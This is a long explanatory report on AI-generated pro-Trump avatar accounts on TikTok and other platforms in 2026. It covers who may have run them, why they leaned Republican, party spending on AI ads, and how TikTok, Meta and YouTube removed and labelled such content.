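Some makers said they only wanted followers and money, but two people behind videos of burning, rubbish-filled English cities said they wanted "to inform voters" about where they thought current trends would lead. They also claimed to be in contact with politicians who supported their videos. These are the makers' own claims, and someone working secretly for a party or a government would have good reason to say they only wanted money.

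The BBC found that videos with similar messages, aimed at the same country, came from several parts of the world and from people with different motives. The 304 pro-Trump accounts could easily have had a similar mixture of operators rather than a single one, which would explain why some belonged to tight clusters while others sold unrelated products. A mixture is also compatible with TikTok's statement that most of the accounts were spam.

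### Has anyone identified the operators since?

No later investigation has named the people behind the 304 accounts. Neither the anonymous operator of Jessica Foster nor the student who created Emily Hart has any known connection to those accounts.

The closest case in American politics is the network of paid actors that Tani exposed in September. A month earlier, the staff of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, were worried that nobody knew the source of a wave of AI-assisted videos about the state's supposed collapse, according to Semafor's *The AI news accounts hyping a blue state dystopia*. People close to Newsom privately suspected a foreign power. Researchers at Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made videos, suspected that a political group was behind some similar channels.

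Tani instead traced one network to Virelox, the company that makes "ghost creator" accounts, and its co-founder Caleb Chan. He found an internal dashboard, reachable through an ordinary Google search, that tracked the network's channels under the label "anti-Dem". The company had also advertised for people to present political news on YouTube. The actor who played "William" confirmed that he was being paid through a broker. When Tani asked who the broker was, the actor replied "Casgains", the name of another of Chan's businesses.

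Tani concluded that Chan was after advertising money. One presenter's history supports the idea that videos like these are made for money. He attacked Trump on one channel until its views declined, then reappeared on a pro-Trump channel, though Chan denied any connection to the second channel. Chan also said that Virelox did not work for campaigns or paying clients. This claim is harder to accept because Chan had previously promoted the company as a service for clients, and the actor described his videos as "paid ads". The evidence is clearer about who ran the channels than about who, if anyone, was paying for them.

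Chan said that his company did not use deepfake avatars, and nothing connects it to the 304 TikTok accounts. It was exposed partly because it used human presenters, whom reporters could find and question. An operator who uses only AI-generated people has no presenters to question, so identifying that operator will probably require a mistake, an insider willing to talk, or the log-in records that TikTok has not released.

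## Why were so many of them pro-Trump?

Nobody has found the operators of the 304 TikTok accounts or been able to ask them why they chose Trump. Conservatives may have been the more profitable audience, or Trump and his circle may have gotten them used to AI images. Someone may have wanted to help Republicans. The imbalance may also have been smaller than it looked, because the people who found the accounts were looking mainly for pro-Trump posts.

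According to The Star, neither the Times nor the researchers it consulted had found similar left-leaning networks by April 2026, though such networks may have existed.

Some AI accounts opposed Trump. One Facebook page, described in an AFP report in The Star, posted images of the president on a tricycle and running from a mob with swords. Few people would take these images for photographs, and they work as jokes whether or not viewers know that AI made them. The pro-Trump videos depend much more on viewers accepting an invented woman as a real voter. A single page also can't create an illusion of consensus the way hundreds of avatars can.

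The anti-Republican accounts that Meta linked to Iran are a closer match, since some posed as everyday Americans. But they are not a left-leaning equivalent of the 304 either, because they belonged to a foreign operation that used AI for only some of its posts.

### Could the search explain the imbalance?

The Times's search started from pro-Trump posts. A left-leaning network with its own captions and faces could have stayed out of sight.

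The researchers did not find any left-leaning accounts, but this is only weak evidence that there were none, because the Times did not report whether they had searched for them. A fair test would use matched phrases, such as "if you support Trump" and "if you can't stand Trump", on new TikTok accounts with equivalent viewing histories.

Still, the search probably doesn't explain the whole imbalance. Hundreds of invented Democrats, some with half a million views on a video, would also have been a major story, and reporters and researchers were already watching for fake accounts. They could easily have missed a network of 20 obscure accounts, so the real ratio may have been much less lopsided than 304 to none, but an even split is hard to believe.

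### Were conservatives the better customers?

The best direct evidence about money comes from the student who created the conservative nurse persona Emily Hart. He said that he made money from her, but that a liberal persona he also tried failed.

This comparison is very weak evidence that the personas' politics explain their different results. One person made one attempt on each side, and he already had advice from Google's chatbot about which side would pay. He may have put less work into the liberal persona or understood her audience less well. Luck also matters a great deal, because a few hits bring in most of the views on accounts like these.

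Failure was also normal for him. Before Emily Hart, he had found that generic pictures of attractive women drew little interest. Suppose one new persona in five succeeds, whatever its politics. A liberal persona would then fail 80% of the time. If liberals were only half as receptive, it would fail 90% of the time. Those rates are so close that a single failure is only weak evidence that liberals are less receptive. Running twenty personas on each side, started together and managed the same way, would give much better evidence.

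Other sellers seemed to think both sides were worth selling to, such as the linked TikTok accounts that sold both parties' merchandise in 2024. One YouTube presenter moved to a pro-Trump channel when his anti-Trump videos lost viewers. This fits the idea that pro-Trump videos were more profitable in 2026, but he is also only one person.

Even a small difference between conservative and liberal audiences could have produced a large imbalance, because operators copy what already works. Emily Hart's creator got the idea from an account showing a blonde military woman who appeared with Trump. If the first few successful accounts happened to be conservative, newcomers would have copied their scripts and faces without checking whether a liberal version would sell. This would also explain why so many accounts looked alike.

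### Were they more used to AI images?

The researchers who spoke to the Times thought the president and his circle had prepared conservative voters to accept memes, influencers and deepfakes. Trump posts a lot of AI material. Citizen Digital's *'Strategic distraction?' Trump ramps up AI memes ahead of midterms* (2026), an AFP report, describes a "relentless stream" that included handcuffed extraterrestrials and a missile command centre in orbit. In a 2025 review, PolitiFact counted at least 14 posts involving AI on the White House's X account since the start of Trump's second term.

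Polls suggest that Republicans are only slightly more comfortable with AI than Americans in general. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) cites figures in which 22% of Republicans called AI mostly good and 27% called it mostly bad.

Being used to AI images could also work against an avatar, because someone who has seen hundreds of them might be quicker to notice that the woman at the racetrack isn't real. The explanation works better if many followers didn't mind that the avatars were fake. Justine Moore, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which invested in Doublespeed, wrote in response to the invented soldier Jessica Foster that she was "genuinely floored by how many dudes are following influencers that are clearly AI." A few of Emily Hart's paying subscribers said they had guessed she wasn't real and would support her anyway. But comments on the TikTok videos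 suggested that many users believed the avatars were real, so tolerance can't be the whole explanation.

### The avatar that Trump reposted

Trump's habit of sharing AI videos gave pro-Trump operators another advantage, because he might share theirs. He did so at least once, with a video from the platinum blonde who had a foreign accent in her first posts, on 15 January 2026, and an American one the next day. The video, which he posted on his own network, Truth Social, made unfounded corruption claims about Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California.

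The repost was probably on Wednesday 28 January, though neither the Times nor AFP gave the date. The Daily Beast's *Newsom Mocks Trump, 79, Over Utterly Deranged Posting Spree* (2026) reports that Trump spent a Wednesday night sharing conspiracy theories and AI-generated news. In one video, a fake blonde newscaster claimed that Newsom was being "pushed to resign" over a scheme to launder drug money with Mexican cartels. IBTimes UK's *Trump Posts 56 Times in One Hour* (2026) reproduces the 29 January reply from Newsom's press office.

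None of these reports names the TikTok account. The match is based on the blonde avatar, the allegation and the time of year, and Trump could have shared two such videos. If the match is correct, the account was 13 days old when Trump promoted it to his 11.6 million Truth Social followers, more than 200 times the roughly 51,000 followers it had on TikTok by April. The Times did not report how many followers the account had before the repost, so it is unclear how much Trump's attention helped.

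Newsom's office replied on X within hours: "The AI robot is lying. Governor Newsom is not Pablo Escobar." The reply was also quoted in TheWrap's *Gavin Newsom Fact-Checks Trump’s Latest Truth Social Tirade*. The office also corrected another AI video from the same night, which falsely claimed that Walmart was closing 85% of its California stores because of a $22 minimum wage, when the state's minimum wage was $16.90.

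Trump's account made 56 posts in an hour, or about one every 64 seconds. At that speed, Trump or whoever was running his account can't have checked much. The repost shows that the woman's video reached him and suited him, but it is poor evidence that he knew she was AI-generated or had any connection with her operator.

The Walmart claim came from the YouTube channel @MeganWright62, according to Semafor. The channel mostly posted AI-generated videos about companies leaving California and shops running out of food. Similar channels described the economic collapse of New York and Illinois, which, like California, are run by Democrats. One of them, New York Reports, first used an AI avatar to present the news, then switched to what seemed to be a real narrator over stock images, so its owner apparently didn't think the avatar was necessary.

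Newsom's office says it has worked with YouTube since January to identify more than 700 accounts that YouTube then removed. Many carried AI-generated material with false or misleading claims about the governor and his state. This suggests that AI spam favoured Republicans well beyond TikTok, but the figure has the same weakness as the Times's count. Newsom's staff were looking for attacks on Newsom and had no reason to search for similar videos about Republican-led states such as Texas.

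### What Republican campaigns did openly

Political ads are a better comparison because researchers looked for AI in the ads of both parties. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university-based group that tracks election advertising, kept a list of 2026 ads made at least partly with AI. Its staff followed news reports, searched for ads with AI disclaimers and watched for AI visuals in the ads they were already tracking (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). They took the spending figures from AdImpact, a company that estimates what advertisers pay.

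| Date of count | AI ads found | Spending on them | Republican share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | Slightly below 83% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 83% |
| 11 October | 220 | More than $137 million | 88% |

*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that Republican candidates and groups also sponsored 81% of the ads in the October count. eNCA put the Democratic share at 12%. The group had found less than $50,000 spent on AI ads in the whole 2024 cycle.

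*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), a short note citing Loreben Tuquero's reporting for Poynter, gives a later and higher figure, reporting that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. If this continues the Wesleyan count, the 90% is more likely to be a share of spending than of ads. The Republican share of spending was already 88%, while the share of ads was 81%. To raise the share of ads to 90%, researchers would have had to find about 200 more ads in a month, all of them Republican.

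These sums are mostly what sponsors paid to show the ads, and some of the ads contain very little AI. A campaign might, for example, use AI only to replace stock footage of a handshake. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) quotes an AdImpact estimate that advertising in the midterms totaled more than $10 billion, so the $137 million was less than 1.4% of it.

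The list is also incomplete because people can't always tell whether an ad used AI. It may overstate the Republican share if deepfakes of opponents get more news coverage than AI-generated scenery in a Democrat's ad, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Republicans did not simply advertise more, either. Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) reported in the same month that Democrats were catching up in the number of Senate ads on broadcast television.

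Travis Ridout, a co-director of the project, attributes the gap to the parties' attitudes toward AI. He told Rogelberg that campaigns worry about how their own voters will react to a new technology, and that Republican leaders' support for AI has made it safer for Republican campaigns to use. Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia, defended releasing a deepfake of the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff by saying that his team was "doing it just like the White House", according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026).

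Democrats risked more by showing voters AI-generated content. Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York ran AI ads and faced a backlash within his own party, which led Semafor to describe Democratic candidates as "politically boxed out" of using AI. Democrats seem to have been more reluctant to show AI to voters than to use it behind the scenes, where the difference between the parties was much smaller. In a March survey quoted by Axios, 64% of Republican consultants and 49% of Democratic ones used AI daily in their work.

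Incumbency doesn't explain the Republican lead either. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) ran AI detectors on text and images collected between 2023 and 2025 from the websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office. Detectable AI material rose significantly, and campaigns often didn't disclose it. Incumbents produced significantly less of it than challengers. Republicans held both houses of Congress before the midterms, so this pattern alone would predict more AI material from Democrats. But the study ended before the 2026 campaign and covered only candidates' own material, while outside groups paid for many of the AI ads.

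### Does this point to a Republican effort behind the avatars?

The ads show that Republicans were more willing than Democrats to put AI-generated content in front of voters. That makes it a little more plausible that Republicans secretly commissioned some of the avatars than that Democrats did. But we would equally expect this if spammers and campaigns had each concluded that conservatives would tolerate AI.

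Doublespeed's co-founder said both parties had also approached the company, although he didn't say how often each had. If political contracts had produced most of the avatars, some left-leaning ones should have turned up too, unless other companies had almost only Republican clients. The offer to the Michigan woman was made on behalf of a group linked to Democrats, so hidden sponsorship was not confined to one party, although most of the invented supporters were pro-Trump.

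Republican campaigns' open use of AI is different because voters can find out who is responsible. The group Front Line Action made the ad that showed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, with cards reading "Death to America". Most viewers would learn little from the group's name, but AFP was able to link it to the Republican senator Ted Cruz and find a filing showing it had spent over $92,000 against El-Sayed.

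A known sponsor matters even when an ad doesn't mention AI. In October, only 27% of the ads on the Wesleyan list mentioned it. The Senate Leadership Fund, which supports Republican candidates, released an unlabelled AI video of Ossoff having beauty treatments. Ossoff could demand that the group take it down, and voters could discount it as the work of his opponents. The woman at the racetrack appears to have no sponsor. She seems to be a stranger giving her own opinion, so viewers have no reason to discount her praise of Trump as advertising.

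## What did TikTok, Meta and YouTube do?

In April 2026, TikTok said it was removing the 304 accounts as spam, and YouTube said it was terminating channels that broke its rules on spam and deceptive practices. Meta said its users must disclose realistic AI-generated content. All three companies were responding to the New York Times, which had been tracking the TikTok accounts since January.

### TikTok

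TikTok could choose from several rules. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), which the company filed with the state's attorney general on 1 April, contains the Community Guidelines in force when the Times article appeared. They banned:

- spam, such as using automation to run many accounts or send repetitive content
- pretending to be a fake person in order to mislead people
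- covert influence operations, including secret coordination between accounts to promote a candidate or political issue
- AI-generated content that misleads people about important public matters, such as a political endorsement that never happened.

The ban on fake people fits the invented Trump supporters best because it applies whether their makers wanted votes or money. The ban on false endorsements could also apply if TikTok read it literally, since no real person was endorsing Trump in the racetrack video. But the two examples just before it concern public figures, so TikTok probably had fake celebrity endorsements in mind.

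The AI-generated Texan who promised Trump voters a new follower may also have broken a milder rule. TikTok doesn't recommend videos in its For You feed if they make "like-for-like" promises or offer false incentives to follow someone, though people can still find them through search or on the account's page.

TikTok concluded that the accounts were spam. It told the Times that it had reviewed all 304, found no sign of covert influence operations and was removing them, according to the article in The Star. The Times had counted the same 304 accounts, so it had presumably sent TikTok a list. Some of the accounts disappeared before the article came out, but the Times did not say whether TikTok or their owners had removed them.

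### What the word "spam" changes

TikTok can ban an account for either spam or covert influence. The classification matters more to other people than to the account's owner, who may not notice a difference.

| | Spam | Covert influence operation |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence TikTok looks for | Automated, repetitive or irrelevant posting, or trade in followers | Coordination, deception and an attempt to sway public debate |
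| What TikTok publishes | Totals for the whole platform | An entry for each network |
| What happens after removal | A ban, which can extend to the owner's other accounts | A ban, plus monitoring and public counts of accounts that return |

TikTok needs less evidence to label accounts as spam than as an influence operation. If it can see one person using software to run 50 accounts, it doesn't need to know who is paying or why. Pegum said influence operations are handled by a full-time team with experts in security, law enforcement and data science, who also follow leads from outside TikTok. In September 2024, TikTok removed 42 accounts aimed at German politics whose operators had coordinated on a separate messaging platform. TikTok did not tell the Times whether it had looked for similar evidence outside its own platform before deciding that the 304 accounts were spam.

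The public also learns less about spam than about influence networks. TikTok's *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* for the third quarter of 2022 listed each influence network's number of accounts and followers, how TikTok had detected it and where it seemed to operate. An entry in the 2023 edition, *Community Guidelines Enforcement*, describes a network run from Venezuela and Panama for a Panamanian audience. TikTok (2025) said these disclosures had become monthly. If TikTok had classified the pro-Trump accounts as an influence network, we would probably know their total following and the country they came from.

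TikTok also reports differently on influence networks and spammers that try to return after a ban. In September 2024, it reported removing 9,743 accounts that belonged to previously disrupted influence networks trying to come back. TikTok also bars banned spammers from using new accounts to continue, but its spam totals don't show how many members of a particular group have tried.

TikTok handled the 304 accounts in the normal way if it was right about them. If not, a political client lost some cheap accounts and the public never heard about the campaign. Outsiders may now be less able to catch such a mistake. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) say in the introduction to their podcast interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that the US government may have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor influence operations.

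### Meta

Meta told the Times that users must disclose when AI has made or edited photorealistic content, or face penalties. It added that AI-generated content can be hard to identify, especially as the technology evolves. The Times did not report that Meta had removed any of the accounts GRAIL found on Facebook and Instagram.

The disclosure rule applies to each post, regardless of how many accounts the owner has or why. Someone could follow it by labelling every video and still run accounts for a hundred invented Trump supporters. A more relevant Meta policy forbids people to misrepresent themselves and covers networks of inauthentic accounts that the same people control in order to deceive users. To apply it to the avatars, Meta would need evidence of common control, but it wouldn't have to prove that any particular video was AI-generated.

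Meta's remark about detection is reasonable for a short video of an unknown woman, but it doesn't explain why Jessica Foster's account stayed up so long, since even some of her commenters could tell she was fake.

Meta did remove her Instagram account, as well as Emily Hart's accounts on Instagram and Facebook. Hill (2026), in *TikTok And Instagram Nix AI-Influencers That Cosplay Black Women*, reported in June that TikTok and Instagram were also taking steps to remove AI influencers who appeared to use Black women's content without consent. Those women had grounds to complain, but nobody is known to have a similar claim over the Black woman in aviators and a MAGA hat who appeared on several of the pro-Trump accounts.

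Like TikTok, Meta describes influence operations separately from ordinary fakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company published a threat report on 11 March that covered covert networks from Russia, Iran and China. The threat report appeared five weeks before the Times article, so it can't contain Meta's response to the article.

### YouTube

YouTube told the Times it was reviewing channels with political AI avatars and terminating those that violated its policy on spam and deceptive practices. It did not say how many it had terminated, and the Times did not report what happened to the nine accounts Alethea found.

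Google, which owns YouTube, publishes a quarterly list of the influence operations it has removed, with the number of channels, their language and the message they promoted. Some of these campaigns seem purely domestic. *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) lists 49 channels linked to India that supported an Indian political party in Punjabi, and *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) lists 16 channels that supported the Indonesian government in Indonesian. A covert American campaign for Trump could therefore qualify for the list, but YouTube can also terminate a channel for spam without listing it.

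YouTube can also stop paying creators. In July 2025 it changed its payment rules to better deal with inauthentic, repetitive videos, and Meta soon took its own measures against unoriginal content, according to Search Engine Journal. Losing the payments might discourage someone who wants advertising money, but it wouldn't discourage someone whose client is paying for the message. More than a year after YouTube's change, Tani still found nearly identical political videos with paid actors reaching millions of viewers.

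### Did the platforms act before reporters asked?

| Accounts | What the platform did | When |
|---|---|---|
| 304 pro-Trump accounts on TikTok | Began removing them as spam | April, after the Times's enquiry |
| Political avatar channels on YouTube | Began terminating those that broke its rules | April, after the Times's enquiry |
| Jessica Foster on Instagram | Removed the account | After the Washington Post's enquiry |
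| Emily Hart on Instagram | Removed the account for "fraudulent" activity | February, about two months before WIRED's article |
| Emily Hart on Facebook | Removed the account | After WIRED's article |
| 20 channels with paid actors on YouTube | Terminated them as spam | September, the month of Tani's report |

Only the removal of Emily Hart from Instagram clearly came before the press coverage. But the table makes the platforms look slower than they are, because reporters mostly write about accounts that are still online. The Times would probably never have seen any avatars that TikTok deleted within an hour of their first post. In 2024, TikTok had removed 14 of NewsGuard's 41 voiceover accounts before NewsGuard contacted the company.

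Still, some fake accounts last long enough to build a large audience. The 101 fake news accounts that Indicator documented on TikTok in 2025 had a combined 5.5 million followers. TikTok removed many of the hoax accounts and videos in Indicator's earlier reports, but only after Indicator had found them. Reporters can find only a few hundred accounts at a time, so automatic detection matters more.

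### TikTok's plan to judge whole accounts

In July 2026, TikTok announced it would test better ways to detect accounts "dedicated to posting AI-generated spam" on sensitive topics. It named politics and current events, financial advice, and medical content, according to ChannelX's *TikTok expands AI literacy initiatives and joins C2PA Steering Committee* (2026).

This approach suits the pro-Trump avatars because their individual videos look harmless. TikTok already checks each video's images, sound and text automatically before it goes up, and may send popular videos to human moderators. Some of the pro-Trump videos passed 500,000 views, so a moderator may have watched them. But a moderator who saw only the racetrack video would have seen a woman who likes Trump and wants to make friends, which is something real people post too.

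An account as a whole reveals much more than a single video. One account that the Times followed changed its avatar six times in 37 videos, which no one could notice from one clip. A reviewer could also check whether every recent post is AI-generated, whether the account keeps repeating one script, and when it was created. *Prompt, Upload, Repeat*, AI Forensics' summary of its study of 354 automated AI accounts, reports that more than 65% dated from early 2025. Removing an account also stops it from posting more videos, which removing a single video does not do.

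Judging accounts also has weaknesses. Some of the 304 accounts mixed Trump with sport, religion or hair removal cream, and TikTok might not consider them "dedicated" to political spam. An operator could also spread the work across so many accounts that no single one looks suspicious. The 13 accounts with the same misspelled bio look much stranger together than separately, so TikTok would need to compare accounts as well as examine each one. Google published a paper in June on a system for finding coordinated groups of accounts that post AI-generated spam, according to Search Engine Journal.

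A strict test would also catch people who openly make AI cartoons or satire. TikTok can't simply treat an account full of AI videos as spam, because it encourages users to make such videos. The July announcement also promoted AI Cast, a feature for making clips with digital avatars of users and their friends. Social Media Today called the platforms' approach confusing because they promote AI while trying to limit the damage from their own tools.

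TikTok didn't say which accounts would qualify, what would happen to them or exactly when the test would begin. It also didn't promise to publish the results. The test may not have included American users, because a separate company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC, has run the US service since 22 January 2026. Without a start date, a region or an error rate, we can't tell whether the test removed any political avatars before the election.

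### What do 86 million removals show?

In the same announcement, TikTok said it had removed more than 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2026, or about 11 every second. At that rate, it would remove 304 accounts in less than half a minute. Yet the Times was finding pro-Trump avatars on TikTok during those same months.

The total doesn't show what share of fake accounts TikTok caught. It caught almost 99% of them if one million others remained, but only half if another 86 million did. To estimate the share, someone would have to investigate a random sample of active accounts and count the fakes.

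Changes in the total are hard to interpret for the same reason. TikTok removed more than 169 million fake accounts worldwide between 7 October and the end of 2023. If the early 2026 figure is also worldwide, the daily rate had fallen by about half, perhaps because TikTok had become better at blocking fake accounts before they opened, because fewer people were trying to open them, or because TikTok was missing more of them.

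TikTok's American company has since reported that it removed more than 14 million fake accounts from April to June and prevented nearly 65 million spam accounts from being created (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data*). The 304 accounts were due for removal in that period, but they would make up only about 0.002% of the 14 million, so the total can't be used to tell whether TikTok removed them.

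TikTok (2025) wrote that automation took down over 85% of the content it removed for breaking its rules, and that it removed 99% of that content before anybody reported it. These percentages can mislead because they are shares of what TikTok removed, so a fake supporter whom nobody detects doesn't lower either figure.

### The likeness detection tool

On 20 November 2026, 17 days after the election, TikTok launched a tool that lets politicians and accounts with many followers find and report AI-generated content that shows them without their consent (CNA, *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally*, 2026). TikTok had been testing such a tool with creators since July, after YouTube introduced a similar one (Priyadarshini, *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool*, 2026).

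To use TikTok's AI detection tool, a user first proves their identity through an outside company (Kitson, *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*, 2026). TikTok then scans its platform automatically and alerts the user to possible matches. The user can review them and report any fakes to moderators, according to the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес (*Полювання на дипфейки*, 2026). The newspaper linked the launch to upcoming elections in nine EU countries, so the tool may not have been aimed mainly at Americans.

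This could help a Senate candidate whose opponents have made a fake video of him, but it can't do much about the woman at the racetrack, because she isn't a real person who could enrol her face.

The tool might catch some videos that combine an invented person with a deepfake of a real one. If Jessica Foster appeared on TikTok beside a deepfake of Trump, it could alert Trump, provided he had enrolled. He would then have to object to the video even though it flatters him. The tool would be less useful to Gavin Newsom against the platinum blonde who accused him of corruption, unless her video also showed an AI-generated version of him, because it looks for his face and not his name.

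Real creators whose videos were copied for the Canadian network have a better case, because the avatars kept their faces. But those with small followings might not qualify for the tool.

### Did the accounts stay down until the election?

It is unclear whether all 304 accounts went offline and stayed offline until 3 November. In April, TikTok said only that it was removing them. AFP described pro-Trump avatars on TikTok in May, though they may not have been among the 304.

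Even if every account stayed down, the people behind them could have opened new ones, as someone did using Jessica Foster's pictures. Influence networks often try this. TikTok removed more than 70,000 accounts for covert influence in 2024, tens of thousands of them from networks trying to return. A spammer might give up more easily and switch topics, but would lose little by trying again because a new video costs only a few dollars.

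TikTok has software that looks for identical or very similar copies of material it has already banned. This should make it harder to upload the video of the blonde at the racetrack again. But the software might miss a video that uses the same script with a different woman and setting, as the videos of the brunette and the redhead did. A researcher checking whether the operators had returned would therefore have to search for the old captions and scripts as well as the old account names.

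TikTok also took some wider steps before the vote. It introduced new guidelines on 24 September, according to a notice reproduced in *Community Guidelines* (2026). Hutchinson (2026) reported in *TikTok outlines US election preparations* that the company set out its plans for the midterms on 5 October and stressed the app's security and reliability.

The year before, YouTube had removed an explicit ban on false claims about the integrity of past elections (Duong, 2025, *YouTube allows claims of fraud in Brazilian elections*). This probably made little difference to the avatars, which mostly praised Trump and talked about current politics.

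The policy executive Joel Kaplan left Meta in October, about two weeks before the vote. He had helped push the company to the right, and an earlier report by Newton, linked in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* (Newton, 2026), described him as a longtime voice for Republicans inside it. His departure came too late to have much effect on how Meta treated the accounts found in April. The linking article, published on election day, was about the election teams set up by companies that develop AI models. Those companies may be able to stop someone from generating a fake voter, but only TikTok or the account's owner can remove one already posted on TikTok.

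## Why were the videos not labelled as AI-generated?

None of the TikTok accounts that the Times reviewed disclosed that their Trump supporters were AI-generated, although TikTok's rules require creators to label realistic AI-generated people. TikTok could also have added labels itself, but the Times reported none. Either the files contained no sign of AI generation that TikTok's systems could read, or the systems missed it. Outsiders can't tell which without the original files.

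### Four ways to get a label

Most labels come from the person who posts the video. On TikTok, a creator can add the label "Creator labeled as AI-generated" or mention AI in a caption, hashtag or sticker. According to Stanusch and colleagues, Meta's rules in 2025 required users to label realistic AI-generated video and audio but not still images. If Meta hadn't changed this by the winter, Jessica Foster's operator had to label her videos but not her photos with Trump.

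Self-disclosure fails when creators have a reason to hide that a video is AI-generated. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) distinguishes self-declared labels, which are reliable only with social enforcement, from signals that make deception burdensome. A spammer who leaves off a label faces no penalty unless somebody notices.

*Content Credentials* are a signed record inside a media file. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) explains that the record can include the AI tool, the author and the editing history. A platform that supports C2PA, the standard behind Content Credentials, can read the record and label the post without asking the creator. But some generators never write a record, and a file can lose its record when it passes through a service that doesn't support the standard. Platforms may also read the record without showing viewers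 anything. Andy Parsons, who works on the standard at Adobe, told Indicator that platforms sometimes use the data only internally.

An *invisible watermark* is a pattern in the picture or sound that people don't notice but matching software can detect. TikTok puts its own watermark on videos made with its AI tools and on uploads that have Content Credentials, according to the Sri Lankan Daily Mirror's *TikTok announces updates designed to increase transparency around AIGC*. TikTok can still recognise these videos if someone later re-edits and uploads them. But the watermark doesn't help it identify a video that was made with another company's generator and uploaded without credentials.

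A *classifier* checks the video itself for traces of AI generation and scores how likely it is to be artificial, so it doesn't depend on the maker or the generator. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that classifiers perform poorly on videos from unfamiliar generators and on altered files. The platform also has to decide what score justifies a label. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine videos would mislabel 10,000 in every million. Raising the threshold would reduce these errors but let more avatars through. TikTok says it uses detection models. Stanusch and colleagues found no automatic tool reliable enough for their study.

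### From the generator to the feed

Nobody knows which software produced the woman at the racetrack, but her video probably went through these stages:

| Stage | Where a label could have come from | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the woman | The generator adds Content Credentials or a watermark | The generator is unknown |
| Adding speech and editing | The software keeps the earlier record or adds its own | The software is unknown |
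| Uploading | The creator discloses the use of AI | No disclosure reported |
| TikTok's automatic checks | TikTok reads a record, detects a watermark or runs a classifier | No automatic label reported |
| After posting | A moderator or viewer notices that she is artificial | TikTok acted on the account as spam after the Times asked |

If an outside generator added no record or watermark identifying a video as AI-generated, and the creator did not disclose it, TikTok would have had to rely on a classifier or a human reviewer to detect it.

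Even large companies' generators may not add Content Credentials. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reported in March 2026 that Meta did not seem to be adding them to images and videos from meta.ai, although Meta is on the steering committee of the coalition behind the standard. Credentials can also be lost when a video is posted. In a Washington Post test described by the AI Incident Database, none of the platforms tested kept the Content Credentials on an AI video or let users see them. Only YouTube indicated that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to click to read.

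Labels can also disappear when people copy videos. Stanusch and colleagues found an AI-generated clip of a huge explosion whose maker had clearly disclosed on YouTube that it was made with AI. Someone then posted it on TikTok, without a label, as real footage from Iran. The pro-Trump accounts shared faces and scripts, so some may have copied their videos from a maker who had labelled the originals, though nobody has found such a source.

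### How often do AI videos get labels?

In June 2025, AI Forensics ran searches on TikTok and reported that 58% of the AI posts in its first collection had no label or other disclosure. In the second collection, ten days later, the share was 41%.

The second figure is doubtful. The researchers' breakdown for that day shows that at most 62% of the AI posts in Spain, 45% in Germany and 23% in Poland had a disclosure. Weighting these shares by the number of AI posts in each country gives about 41% overall, so the researchers may have reported the share with a disclosure as the share without one. If so, more than half of the posts in both collections had no disclosure.

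Creators had added all but one of the official TikTok labels in the study, so TikTok's automatic systems contributed almost none. Labels appeared on 53% of posts made entirely of AI imagery, compared with 17% of posts that mixed AI with other footage.

Indicator tested the automatic systems more directly by posting AI images and videos it had made itself.

| Study | AI posts checked | Labelled |
|---|---|---|
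| Stanusch and colleagues, June 2025 | 13 on Instagram | 3 (23%) |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 on five platforms | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 images (14%) |

In October, TikTok labelled only the videos that Indicator had made with TikTok's own tool. It did better in March, but still missed about two thirds. Whether a post got a label depended on the generator, the upload device and the platform.

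Some labelling failures came from incompatible metadata. *AI disclosure on social media*, by the news media standards body IPTC, reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube failed to recognise some Meta AI images that Instagram recognised, because Meta used a different kind of metadata.

The AI-generated content in these tests was probably easier to label than the pro-Trump avatars, because Indicator made it with well-known generators from Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which had promised to help with labelling. An operator who wanted to pass off an invented woman as a real voter could have chosen a tool from a company that had made no such promise.

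In a July 2026 study of AI pundits, Sadek and Turner found labels on most of the YouTube videos but saw none on similar material on other platforms. YouTube and TikTok both require creators to disclose realistic synthetic people, so that rule alone can't explain the difference. Labelling didn't keep the channels online, and YouTube had removed more than 200 of them by the time the study came out.

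A label also does little if viewers don't see it. Stanusch and colleagues found that TikTok's official labels were visible in both the app and the browser, but creators could put their own disclosures deep in a list of hashtags. Instagram often hid its label behind a click and didn't show it at all on its website. One Instagram video showed AI-generated street interviews with Iranians after an imagined fall of their government. Its description began "EXCLUSIVE: Interviewing Iranians", and viewers had to expand the text to find "#ai".

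### What do three billion labels show?

C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had labelled over 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated. The labels came from Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and creators. The earlier announcement in the Daily Mirror put the total at 1.3 billion. During this period, some unlabelled pro-Trump avatars got more than 500,000 views.

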